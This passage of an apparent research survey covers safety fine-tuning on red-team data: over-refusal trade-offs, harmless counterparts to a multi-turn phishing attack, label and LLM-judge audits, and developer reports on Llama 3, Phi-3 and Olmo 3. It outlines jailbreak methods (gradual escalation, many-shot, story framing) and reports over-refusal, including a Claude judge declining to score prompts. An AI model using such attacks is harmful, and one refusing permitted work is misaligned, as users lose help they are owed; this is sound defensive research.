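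These percentages come from 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests. Between the second and third rounds, refusals of harmless requests fell from eight to four, which fits the purpose of the new examples. Safety rose over the same period because the model refused one more harmful request.

### The scan from 10% to 60% general data

Menezes and colleagues then kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and varied the share of general data across six runs, five of which are in the table. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered.

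| General data | Harmful refused (of 16) | Harmless refused (of 34) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 | 80.7 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 | 92.1 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 | 92.5 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 | 90.7 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 | 90.9 |

They recommend 40% and describe 40% to 50% as the best range, though they call the finding exploratory. The 60% run scores slightly higher on their own measure, so the score does not support stopping at 50%. The apparent rise in over-refusal at 60% consists of two extra refusals. Two refusals out of 34 requests are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%, and four with a rate of about 5% to 27% (95% intervals). On the safety test, 15 refusals out of 16 are compatible with a true refusal rate of 72% to 99%. The team trained only one model at each share, so chance differences between runs add further uncertainty.

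The fall from 11 unnecessary refusals to 2 is large enough to be reasonable evidence that 10% general data was too little for this model, but the scan doesn't show which share between 30% and 60% is best. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the share, because adding general data increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 4,500.

### Why the share of ordinary data is not enough

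The range from Manacá does not carry over to at least one multi-turn dataset. Ordinary chat made up about 67% of the SFT data in *X-Boundary*, but over-refusal on XSTest still rose on every model:

| Model | XSTest refused before | XSTest refused after | ActorAttack success before | ActorAttack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.8% | 27.2% | 58.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 46.0% | 76.0% | 21.0% |
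| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.0% | 53.6% | 70.0% | 37.5% |

The effect of a given share of safety examples also depends on the safety dataset. *DataRx* (2026) varied this share while fine-tuning three models on school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. With one safety dataset, Aegis, a few examples greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again.

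Ordinary instructions rarely resemble attacks, so they teach a model little about when not to refuse. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with harmless prompts that do resemble attacks. A language model rewrote prompts until a safety classifier flagged them, and a second check confirmed that they were still harmless. A professional annotator judged 91% of a sample of 200 suitable. The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model on three datasets of 2,400 examples each. The table gives averages over several tests.

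| Training data | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with safe responses | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless look-alikes with helpful answers | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

The mixed dataset lowered safety by about two points and halved over-refusal, though it still left over-refusal at 27.7%. A larger dataset of harmful requests with safe responses, but no look-alikes, did not reduce over-refusal in the same way. A model trained on it refused 52% of harmless requests after 2,400 examples and 49% after all 19,000.

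### A harmless counterpart to the phishing dialogue

A look-alike can be any harmless prompt with alarming words. A harmless counterpart is closer to a specific attack, because its author starts from that attack and changes only what makes it harmful.

The counterpart to the phishing dialogue could begin with the same question about why people fall for such emails. In the second turn, the user asks for a notice warning staff about emails that pretend to come from their bank, and the model suggests what to cover. In the third, the user says the notice is for a staff training course and asks for only the opening paragraph. In the fourth, the user types "Good, now finish it", and the model should write the rest.

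The two dialogues share a topic, a stated purpose and a final message, so to get both right, a model has to use what the earlier turns show about the text it is finishing. A model that learned to refuse all talk of fake bank emails would fail on the counterpart, and one that always finished what it started would fail on the attack.

An attack and its counterpart are two prompts, each with its own correct response, whereas a DPO pair has one prompt and two responses. Together, the attack and counterpart help the model learn which requests to refuse. The counterpart works as a supervised example, with the finished notice as the target. It could also form its own DPO pair, with the finished notice chosen over an unnecessary refusal, as in some of Kobza and colleagues' pairs.

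Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca training examples with just 248 harmless counterparts of attack prompts. The model's refusals of ordinary user questions from the Koala test set fell from 57.22% to 21.11%, but attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. The drop in refusals is probably exaggerated, because the Alpaca version also refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems, which suggests that something else had gone wrong in that run. Closeness to the attack also mattered among the counterparts. With versions that had lost one detail of the original, Koala refusals rose to 54.56% and attack success fell to 3.46%.

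### Political persuasion: two runs and two tests

López-Ávila and colleagues provide the clearest example of training without harmless data. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B only on refusals of requests for political manipulation, about 40,400 in total. After four passes through the data, the model refused 84.75% of such requests in a test, up from 9.47%. Unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training data covered only politics.

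However, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 5 of 250 (2%) to 185 of 250 (74%), so much of the apparent gain in general safety may come from indiscriminate refusal.

They tested counterparts in a separate run, using a different test made up of 1,539 pairs of prompts. Each pair has one harmless and one harmful prompt on the same political subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious. The researchers' rule is meant for products that must avoid persuasion, so it treats as harmful what many people would consider an ordinary political opinion.

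The training data for this run already contained about 32,400 refusals. The researchers added 4,986 harmless counterparts and applied the same penalty to the answers as when they compared outside answers with Qwen's own.

| Prompts in the held-out pairs | Refused without counterparts | Refused with counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful | 91.88% | 87.72% |

With the counterparts, the model answered 443 more of the harmless prompts but refused 64 fewer of the harmful ones. This is a good trade-off if most users ask honest questions, but less so if most are attackers. The size of the drop in refusals is uncertain, because changing the random seed moved refusals of harmful prompts by up to 3.1 points in other runs. There is stronger evidence that these refusals do drop, since they also fell by 2.9 and 4.4 points in two further comparisons.

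The 4.16% can't be compared with the 74% on XSTest, because both the runs and the prompts differ. XSTest covers everyday questions with alarming words, while the held-out pairs are all political. A further comparison used both tests on the same two models, each trained for twelve passes through the data. Adding counterparts cut refusals of the harmless political prompts from 53.0% to 4.6%, but XSTest refusals stayed at 13.2%. The counterparts had improved the model's judgement on political prompts, but not on everyday questions with alarming words.

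To address that second problem, the researchers generated 11,955 harmless prompts of 18 types, such as a question about competitive games that uses the word "shoot". Adding these prompts reduced refusals on XSTest. Their effect on safety is less clear, because the paper's text reports fewer unsafe responses than with refusals alone, while a figure caption reports a rise from near zero.

### The wording of the refusals

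Over-refusal can also change greatly when the prompts and their proportions stay the same. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the wording of the responses to the harmful requests. A typical response opened with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and gave a reason. In another version, they deleted the stock sentence and kept the reason.

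| Responses used to train Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

MaliciousInstruct, like AdvBench, contains harmful requests, so lower is better in the last two columns. Removing the stock sentence greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly worsened the result on one of the two safety tests. Average attack success on four harder tests, including jailbreaks, was 20% without the sentence and 21% with it. Kim and Kim argue that a stock opening repeated across many harmful requests becomes associated with their surface wording, whereas a reason that names the act, such as counterfeiting money, ties the response more closely to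 what the user wants.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that over-refusal fell after a model was fine-tuned against many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer harmless OR-Bench prompts and no fewer harmful ones. Its refusals also changed from terse, generic sentences to ones that addressed the particular request. This change fits Kim and Kim's explanation, although the experiment did not test wording separately.

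## Audits of safety labels and comparisons with human-labelled data

"Human data" in a red-team dataset can mean that people attacked the model, labelled its responses or wrote safe replacements. In Ganguli and colleagues' work, crowdworkers attacked and labelled, but models wrote every response. In Amazon's competition, programs attacked and responded, and people only labelled. The experiments on who writes the safe response included human-written refusals. Labels raise a separate problem because they determine whether a response becomes an example to imitate or a failure to correct.

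### How often experts disagree

For 3,900 of the Amazon conversations, Goyal and colleagues publish how the three expert annotators voted:

| Annotators who saw a successful attack | Conversations | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 2,616 | Defence |
| 1 of 3 | 691 | Defence |
| 2 of 3 | 369 | Attack |
| 3 of 3 | 224 | Attack |

The annotators split on 1,060 conversations, or 27%. Unanimity on the other 73% sounds good, but most conversations were successful defences, so even annotators who guessed would often have agreed. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

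$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two annotators of the same conversation agreed, and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. All three pairs of annotators agree in a unanimous conversation, and only one pair does in a split one, so $P_o = (2{,}840 + 1{,}060/3)/3{,}900 = 0.819$. About 18% of all votes were for an attack, so two unrelated votes would match with probability $0.18^2 + 0.82^2 = 0.705$. Kappa is then 0.385, which means the annotators achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement on chance.

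The majority labels don't show that annotators disagreed much more often about "failed" conversations than "successful" ones. One annotator disagreed with the majority on 62% of the attack labels, but only 21% of the defence labels. A developer who kept only unanimous labels would lose about a fifth of the defences for SFT and more than three-fifths of the failures for DPO. Hiring one annotator per conversation would have been cheaper, but a randomly chosen annotator would have contradicted the majority in about 353 conversations (9%).

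A dissenting vote is not necessarily a mistake, because the annotators were judging whether a request was malicious, and many cybersecurity requests have both honest and criminal uses. They agreed slightly less about explanations (kappa 0.334) than about code (0.400). The 3,900 conversations seem to come from the first tournament, because their 593 attack labels nearly match the 587 that Amazon reports for that round. Amazon revised its guidelines five times, partly in response to what it learned during the competition, so agreement may have improved later.

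### What people chose in HH-RLHF

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) is one of the best-known collections of human preferences. For its harmlessness part, crowdworkers attacked a model and picked the more harmful of two responses, as in Ganguli and colleagues' work. The other response was then labelled "chosen".

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 chosen responses, picked at random, and sorted them into three groups:

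| Group | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Wrote nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Complied, or expressed harmful opinions about a group |

Fewer than one in eight of the chosen responses were answers a developer would want a model to imitate. The largest group of them was harmless only because the model had failed to answer. In one example, a user asked for a list of perverse words and the assistant printed a placeholder instead of a word.

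The audit has the same weakness as the labels it examines, since the researchers sorted the conversations themselves, with one person judging each. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, kappa between the two rounds was 0.50. The overall shares were similar, with 54 acceptable responses in one round and 60 in the other, although the published counts for one round add up to 413 rather than 400. Individual labels are therefore uncertain, but the low share of acceptable responses seems reliable.

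Most of this is due to the question crowdworkers were asked, which had no option for rejecting both responses, and to the weak models that wrote the responses. More careful workers would have made the same choices.

SFT on the chosen responses would train a model to imitate harmful text in more than two-fifths of the examples. DPO would at least push the model towards the less harmful response, but many of its pairs would contain two failures, and training on such pairs reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. SafeDPO couldn't filter out these pairs, because HH-RLHF has no safety label for each response. BeaverTails has these labels, because its annotators checked every answer against 14 categories of harm before ranking any. Chehbouni and colleagues report that 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails were also harmful, but a developer can use the labels to find these answers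 and swap or remove them.

### Training on HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older base models on the dataset, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO. They picked models with little or no earlier safety training so that any change would come from the data. For comparison, they trained each model on the helpfulness part alone. The table gives refusal rates on XSTest.

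| Model | Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 62.5% | 26.0% |

Even with so few acceptable responses, the harmlessness data made the models refuse harmful prompts far more often. But the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that also counts apologies for not understanding the prompt. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on only the helpful part. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from imitating the unhelpful responses in the training data.

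Refusal rates for harmless prompts also varied widely depending on which group the prompt mentioned. The researchers rewrote XSTest's prompts about discrimination to mention 50 different groups. GPT-2 refused 92% of the harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part of the dataset than in the helpfulness part, so the model could learn to treat them as signs of an attack.

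To test this, the researchers removed all pairs whose prompts contained any of the 50 terms, about 4% of the training data. GPT-2's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2%, but its refusals of harmful ones also fell, from 61.2% to 49.2%. Pythia's refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly. The test supports the explanation for some models, but it concerns the choice of prompts. No model was trained on the acceptable responses alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the other 88% of responses did.

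### A judge that declines to judge

Automatic judges are cheaper than annotators, but they have problems too. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score Manacá and its rivals on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench with six safety questions. Claude refused to score two of the six, regardless of the response. The API returns a refusal as a normal successful reply, so the script raised no error and averaged the remaining four.

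The final Manacá model averaged 9.00 out of 10 on safety and its closest rival averaged 9.75, but each average covered only four responses because two questions had no score. Every model was missing the same two scores, so the comparison between models was still fair in that respect. The team searched its records and found the same problem in all eight earlier reports that had used this test. It now prints the number of scored responses next to each average.

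The same fault could do more damage in a training pipeline. A judge is most likely to refuse to score the most sensitive material. A script that drops unscored responses would then remove some of the most serious attacks from the dataset, and one that treats a missing score as zero would label every response to those attacks a failure, including good refusals. Counting the judge's refusals separately avoids both errors.

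Simple programs can also mislabel a refusal: of the six failures that Manacá's keyword check implied, only one was real.

### How wording and style change the labels

Researchers usually treat the written instructions they give a judge as a minor detail. Zhang (2026) tested this assumption in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* by writing 12 versions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same set of responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests.

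Claude labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the wording of the judge prompt. For 400 responses, that range would mean about 53 to 150 failures to correct. Small changes in wording could produce most of this difference. Two versions of the prompt gave rates of 13.3% and 33.3%, although both cast the judge as an expert and asked it to assess the response claim by claim. One described the judge as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and the other as a "seasoned content safety specialist".

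The danger was concentrated in copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 percentage points across the 12 versions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and cybercrime varied by only 3.5. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is a matter of interpretation, so small changes in the instructions can change the label. A dataset of phishing attacks would probably be less affected. The experiment included no human labels, so it can't show which version was most accurate.

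Deliberately changing a judge's instructions can have too little effect on its verdicts. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information, but rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing standards. For example, if a developer allows sample phishing emails for verified security trainers, a judge may still label those emails as failures even when its instructions include this rule.

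The style of a response also affects how accurately judges label it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had not changed how harmful the responses were. But HarmBench's judge missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% in story form. Another judge, WildGuard, missed 2% and 12%. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges tested.

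A judge that is weaker on stories is a particular problem for red-team data, because many attacks ask for harmful information in the form of fiction. The judge will miss more failures in those dialogues, and if the script then trains on everything the judge passed, the model learns to comply with these attacks.

High agreement across languages can also be misleading. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges assessed answers to questions in areas such as finance, in English and in five translations. One judge, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.09. These figures imply that the judge rated fewer than 1% of the answers unsafe, and that when it flagged an answer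 in one language, it usually passed the same answer in the others.

GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers and was also one of the judges, gave every answer the same safety verdict in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the English answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The judges agreed much more about violence and other obvious harms. High raw agreement is not very informative when nearly all the labels are the same.

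### From wrong labels to wrong training records

A judge makes two kinds of error. It can miss a failure by labelling a harmful response safe, or raise a false alarm by labelling a safe response harmful. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful responses, $m$ the share of those that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it flags. If a developer trains on every response the judge passes, the share of harmful SFT examples is

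$$\frac{hm}{hm + (1-h)(1-f)}$$

If the developer uses every flagged response as the rejected one in a DPO pair, the share of rejected responses that are actually safe is

$$\frac{(1-h)f}{(1-h)f + h(1-m)}$$

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and 2,000 are harmful. With WildGuard's error rates, the judge misses 40 harmful responses and flags 960 safe ones as harmful. The SFT set has 7,080 examples, 40 of them harmful. The DPO set has 2,920 pairs, and in 960 of them the rejected response is safe. The next table repeats this calculation for the four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested.

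| Judge | Failures missed | False alarms | SFT examples that are harmful | DPO rejected responses that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 0.6% | 33% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 1.1% | 33% |
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 22% | 3.7% | 50% |
| Same, on stories | 36% | 14% | 9.5% | 47% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 12.2% | 44% |

Missed failures mainly harm SFT, while false alarms mainly harm DPO. Even with either of the two most accurate judges, a third of the rejected responses in a DPO set would be safe. Some of these would be good refusals, as may also have happened in Wang and colleagues' worst datasets. Others would be helpful answers to harmless questions, and pairing those with refusals as the preferred responses would teach the model to over-refuse.

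False alarms make up a larger share of the rejected responses as the model gets safer. If only 500 of the 10,000 responses are harmful, WildGuard correctly flags 490 of them but also flags 1,140 safe ones, so 70% of the rejected responses are safe. A team that repeats the process over several rounds, as Guo and colleagues did, could have mostly valid pairs in the first round and mostly false ones by the last. Requiring a clear difference in score between the two responses would help, since a false alarm and its safe correction often have similar scores.

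The error rates are rough. Each comes from 50 responses, so WildGuard's 2% is a single mistake. A judge's rates will differ on another dataset. The calculation also assumes that errors are equally likely in every conversation, but the results for stories show that they tend to cluster.

### AI and human preference labels in Constitutional AI

A few studies have compared complete datasets with human-labelled ones. The best-known early case is the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI (2022), where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's. The model in training generated two responses to each of about 183,000 red-team prompts. Another model used a principle from the constitution to estimate the probability that each response was the better one. These probabilities were the labels used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for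 reinforcement learning. People still provided the helpfulness labels.

Crowdworkers found the model trained without human harmlessness labels less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The comparison doesn't show that the AI's labels were more accurate. The model trained on AI labels had first been through SFT on corrected responses, while the other went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The standard for judging refusals had also changed. In the final test, crowdworkers were told to prefer refusals that included an explanation to evasive ones, whereas Anthropic's older human labels had often rewarded evasion. The audit of HH-RLHF found the same tendency, as many of the chosen responses were unhelpful.

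A cleaner test would have people and a model label the same pairs of responses, train two copies of one model, one on each set of labels, and compare the results. Eiras and colleagues compared model judges with people on fixed responses but did not train on the labels.

### Automatic pairs and human-supervised pairs

*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, a paper from Samsung's research institute in Bangalore, makes a more recent comparison with human-labelled data. Its method, Self-MOA, attacks a small model, automatically scores the responses for safety and helpfulness, and builds preference pairs from them. The model trains on these pairs in batches of about 1,000, and after each batch the attacks continue against the updated model. On four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the team compared Self-MOA with training on about 70,000 human-supervised pairs from PKU, the source of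 the data used for SafeDPO.

The abstract gives a 12.41% improvement in safety with as little as 11 times less data. No result in the body of the paper has exactly that value:

| Comparison | Test | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-MOA and starting model | Six attack datasets | +41.2% | −9.4% |
| | SALAD-Bench | +35.0% | +0.3% |
| Self-MOA and PKU-trained model | Six attack datasets | +17.1% | −6.75% |
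| | SALAD-Bench | +12.3% | +7.5% |
| | Human ratings | +7.9% | +2.7% |

SALAD-Bench is a large collection of harmful questions. The abstract's figure is closest to the 12.3% gain over the PKU-trained models on this test, so it may be a slightly different average of the same results. All of these figures are relative changes in a score, not reductions in attack success rate. The reduction in data also varied by model, from 6 to 11 times, which corresponds to roughly 6,000 to 12,000 automatic pairs.

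The human ratings make the advantage look less general. Annotators scored responses to 30 prompts per model, with higher scores for safer responses:

| Model | Starting model | PKU-trained | Self-MOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.10 | 2.13 | 3.20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.97 | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.43 | 3.37 | 3.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.77 | 3.80 | 3.67 |

The PKU-trained version was safer on two of the four models. Self-MOA's entire average advantage comes from Gemma-2, and without that model the two methods score 3.60 and 3.61. Training on the PKU data hardly changed Gemma-2, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. Only one person rated each response, so the differences on the other models could easily be noise. About 10,000 automatic pairs seem to have done roughly as well as 70,000 human-supervised ones, which is still a useful result for a team with little money.

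Self-MOA's result can't be attributed to labels alone, because it also used different prompts, aimed at each model's current weaknesses, and took its responses from the model in training. Irpan and colleagues' results and those in *More is Less* suggest that fresh responses from the model itself can help, whoever labels them. The automatic data also included some human work, since the attack generator learned from 300 hand-rewritten examples how to disguise requests.

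The team also took the unusual step of first removing the models' existing safety training, by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers. This gave every method the same unsafe baseline, but the models had already learned to refuse once, and restoring that behaviour may take less data than teaching it for the first time. The team warns that results may differ for models that still have their safety training.

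The loss raises a further doubt. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the safety scores of the chosen and rejected responses. As printed, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\Delta - 0.99\,(s^+ - s^-)\right]\right)$$

The chosen response is the more *helpful* one, and safety affects the loss only through the last term. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, that term changes a pair's initial weight from 0.5 to between 0.475 and 0.525. Training therefore pushes towards the more helpful response almost as strongly when it is unsafe as when it is safe. The original loss divides by the weight on helpfulness, which is 0.01 here, so safety counts 100 times as much. The team removed the division because it caused very large updates.

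If the team trained with this loss, the gain in safety probably came from a helpfulness judge that rated safe answers higher. Kim and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's ratings did the same. People who label helpfulness separately from safety, as PKU's annotators did, can mark a harmful answer as the more helpful one. The loss may therefore have put the human-labelled data at a disadvantage, depending on how the team prepared the PKU pairs.

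The evidence on over-refusal is limited. Self-MOA's helpfulness score on harmless requests averaged 0.7% higher than that of the PKU-trained models, but the average covers only two sets of prompts. It excludes XSTest's harmless prompts, which the paper lists among its tests.

### Where human labels still matter

Labelling every response by hand is rarely worth the effort when the harm is obvious, since automated judges do well on requests about violence. People are more useful for checking the judge's labels. In the example with 500 harmful responses, WildGuard flags 1,630 of 10,000. By reading only those, people could remove most of the 1,140 false alarms from the DPO data with about a sixth of the work of labelling everything.

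Missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among the 8,370 responses that the judge passed. People can check a random sample of these. If they read 300 and find nothing harmful, the true share is probably below 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Separate samples for fiction, other languages and late turns in long conversations are useful because the error rate can be high in one of these groups even when the average is low.

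Human labels are also needed when a developer's rules differ from common practice. The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested tended to keep to their own standards, so agreement among several of them would not show that they had applied a new rule. Human labels are needed for financial advice too, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges disagreed about what counts as safe. In both cases, someone has to decide what the product should do before any label can be correct.

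A single human label is also not enough on such questions. Meta found errors and inconsistencies in the human data for Llama 3, particularly where the safety policy was subtle. If developers keep all the votes, as Amazon did, they can train on the clear cases and send the disputed ones back for review. Annotators should also judge each response separately before comparing the two, and be able to reject both.

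## Reports from the developers of released models

Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have described how they use red-team attacks to train the models they release. Their reports rarely include the comparison runs needed to attribute a result to one dataset or training method.

### Meta's safety data for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tried to lower both the share of responses that broke its safety policies and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. Meta measured these rates with internal tests of more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, including some multi-turn conversations.

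People working for outside vendors wrote most of the safety data, and Meta built AI-assisted tools to help find errors and inconsistencies in it. Meta concluded from "extensive ablations" that quality mattered more than quantity, but it didn't publish the results, so we don't know how much harm the bad examples did. When it built Llama Guard 3, Meta also compared human and model labels and found that the human labels were slightly better for users' prompts, especially when it was hard to tell whether a prompt was harmless.

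Meta added synthetic attacks to the human ones. It generated them by prompting models with examples, altering existing attacks to follow newly discovered methods, and using Rainbow Teaming, a program that searches for attacks differing from one another in several ways. To limit over-refusal, Meta also collected "borderline" prompts, which resemble attacks but which the model should answer, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

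Meta wanted refusals to be more pleasant to read, so it set their tone with a written guideline. A model rewrote older refusals to match the guideline, people edited some of them, and a classifier checked the results. Kim and Kim's results suggest that the wording of refusals can also change how often a model refuses harmless requests, but Meta doesn't report whether that happened.

The training itself began with SFT on the safety data and ordinary data together, with more borderline examples in the areas where Meta found it hardest to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. DPO followed, with both attacks and borderline prompts among the preference pairs. Meta found that pairs worked especially well when the two responses were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that the inner product of their embeddings was close to zero. This fits Razin and colleagues' theory of likelihood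 displacement. If the embeddings are the sums $S^+$ and $S^-$ in the CHES score, an inner product of zero leaves

$$\text{CHES} = -\lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

which is well below zero, and low scores predict that the chosen response will keep its probability. However, Meta doesn't identify the embedding space or give results for other pairs, so this isn't a test of the theory.

The most informative experiment varied the mix of safety and ordinary data in SFT for two sizes of model. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data to be about as safe as the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model was also better at distinguishing attacks from borderline prompts, so it could be safe with fewer unnecessary refusals. A proportion that works for one model, such as the 40% of general data recommended for Manacá, may therefore be wrong for a model of another size.

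Meta's red team found that gradually escalating conversations could lead to very harmful responses, and that a model had difficulty stopping once it had started to write harmful text. For a related attack, the many-shot jailbreak, Meta used SFT examples with unsafe responses in the context and a safe response as the target. A record that keeps $a_3$ in the context and trains on $c_4$ has the same form. Meta reports that this training greatly reduced harmful responses, even when the attack contained 256 unsafe examples, with little or no effect on over-refusal. Meta had no harmless prompts for the many-shot test, so the claim about over-refusal must be based on other tests.

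Meta compared the finished model with competitors, whose names it withheld because nobody outside the company could reproduce the tests. It did not publish a comparison with a version of Llama 3 trained without safety DPO, or with one trained on the vendors' uncorrected data.

### Microsoft's repeated cycle for Phi-3

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft trained three small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, by repeating five steps:

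1. Assemble safety data from public datasets and from earlier red-team findings.
2. Train with SFT and then DPO, mixing the safety data into both.
3. Run benchmarks to choose which versions to send to the red team.
4. Have an independent red team attack those versions.
5. Identify the remaining weaknesses and start again.

Microsoft used public data that included HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and had GPT-4 write new responses for some of it. This would have avoided many of the poor responses that Chehbouni and colleagues later found in both datasets. For weaknesses that the red team reported, Microsoft built either SFT examples or preference pairs, "depending on their effectiveness". The report gives neither the criteria for this choice nor the results behind it, though a developer with a failed dialogue has to make the same choice.

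The red team used GPT-4 to conduct attacks of five or eight turns, and people tried more gradual attacks by hand. After several rounds of the cycle, the share of harmful responses to the red team's prompts fell by 75% on average. Microsoft doesn't say whether it kept these prompts out of the training data. If it didn't, some of the improvement may be limited to attacks in that data. The figure also reflects every change made during the cycle, so the effects of SFT, DPO or any one dataset can't be separated.

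Microsoft also ran the finished models and several competitors on XSTest:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Microsoft describes Llama 3 as comparable to Phi-3-medium but slightly better. That understates the difference on harmless prompts, where Phi-3-medium refused 31 of 250 and Llama refused 6. Llama also refused slightly more of the harmful prompts. Without XSTest results from before the cycle, we can't tell whether it made over-refusal worse.

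The models differed much less on Microsoft's automated multi-turn jailbreak test. Between 10.7% and 12.3% of the Phi-3 models' responses were at least slightly harmful, compared with 15.0% for the older Phi-2, which had refused only 1.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts. Multi-turn role play still drew harmful responses from a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in all four languages the red team tried. The cycle seems to have improved safety more for plain requests than for multi-turn conversations.

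### Testing each stage of Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) released a fully open family of models, with versions from the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages, so outsiders can see how safety changed between stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve of the 7-billion-parameter versions, from branches including one that answers directly (Instruct) and one that reasons first (Think). The table gives the share of unsafe answers on two sets of harmful requests.

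| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

After SFT, both branches were much safer than the base model. DPO then raised the share of unsafe answers in both. Reinforcement learning lowered that share on SORRY-Bench, but the Instruct model was safest right after SFT.

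This doesn't show that DPO on red-team pairs is harmful, because the stages differed in their data and goals. For example, pairs chosen for general quality could weaken refusals a model learned earlier. Developers who add safety data only to SFT should therefore test safety again after every later stage.

### Reinforcement learning on attack prompts

For reinforcement learning, a developer keeps only the context of a failed dialogue, has the model write new responses to it, and rewards the better ones. Nobody has to write $c_4$, and the responses can't go out of date because the model writes them all itself. The scoring rule has to be accurate, since any mistake in it affects every response it scores.

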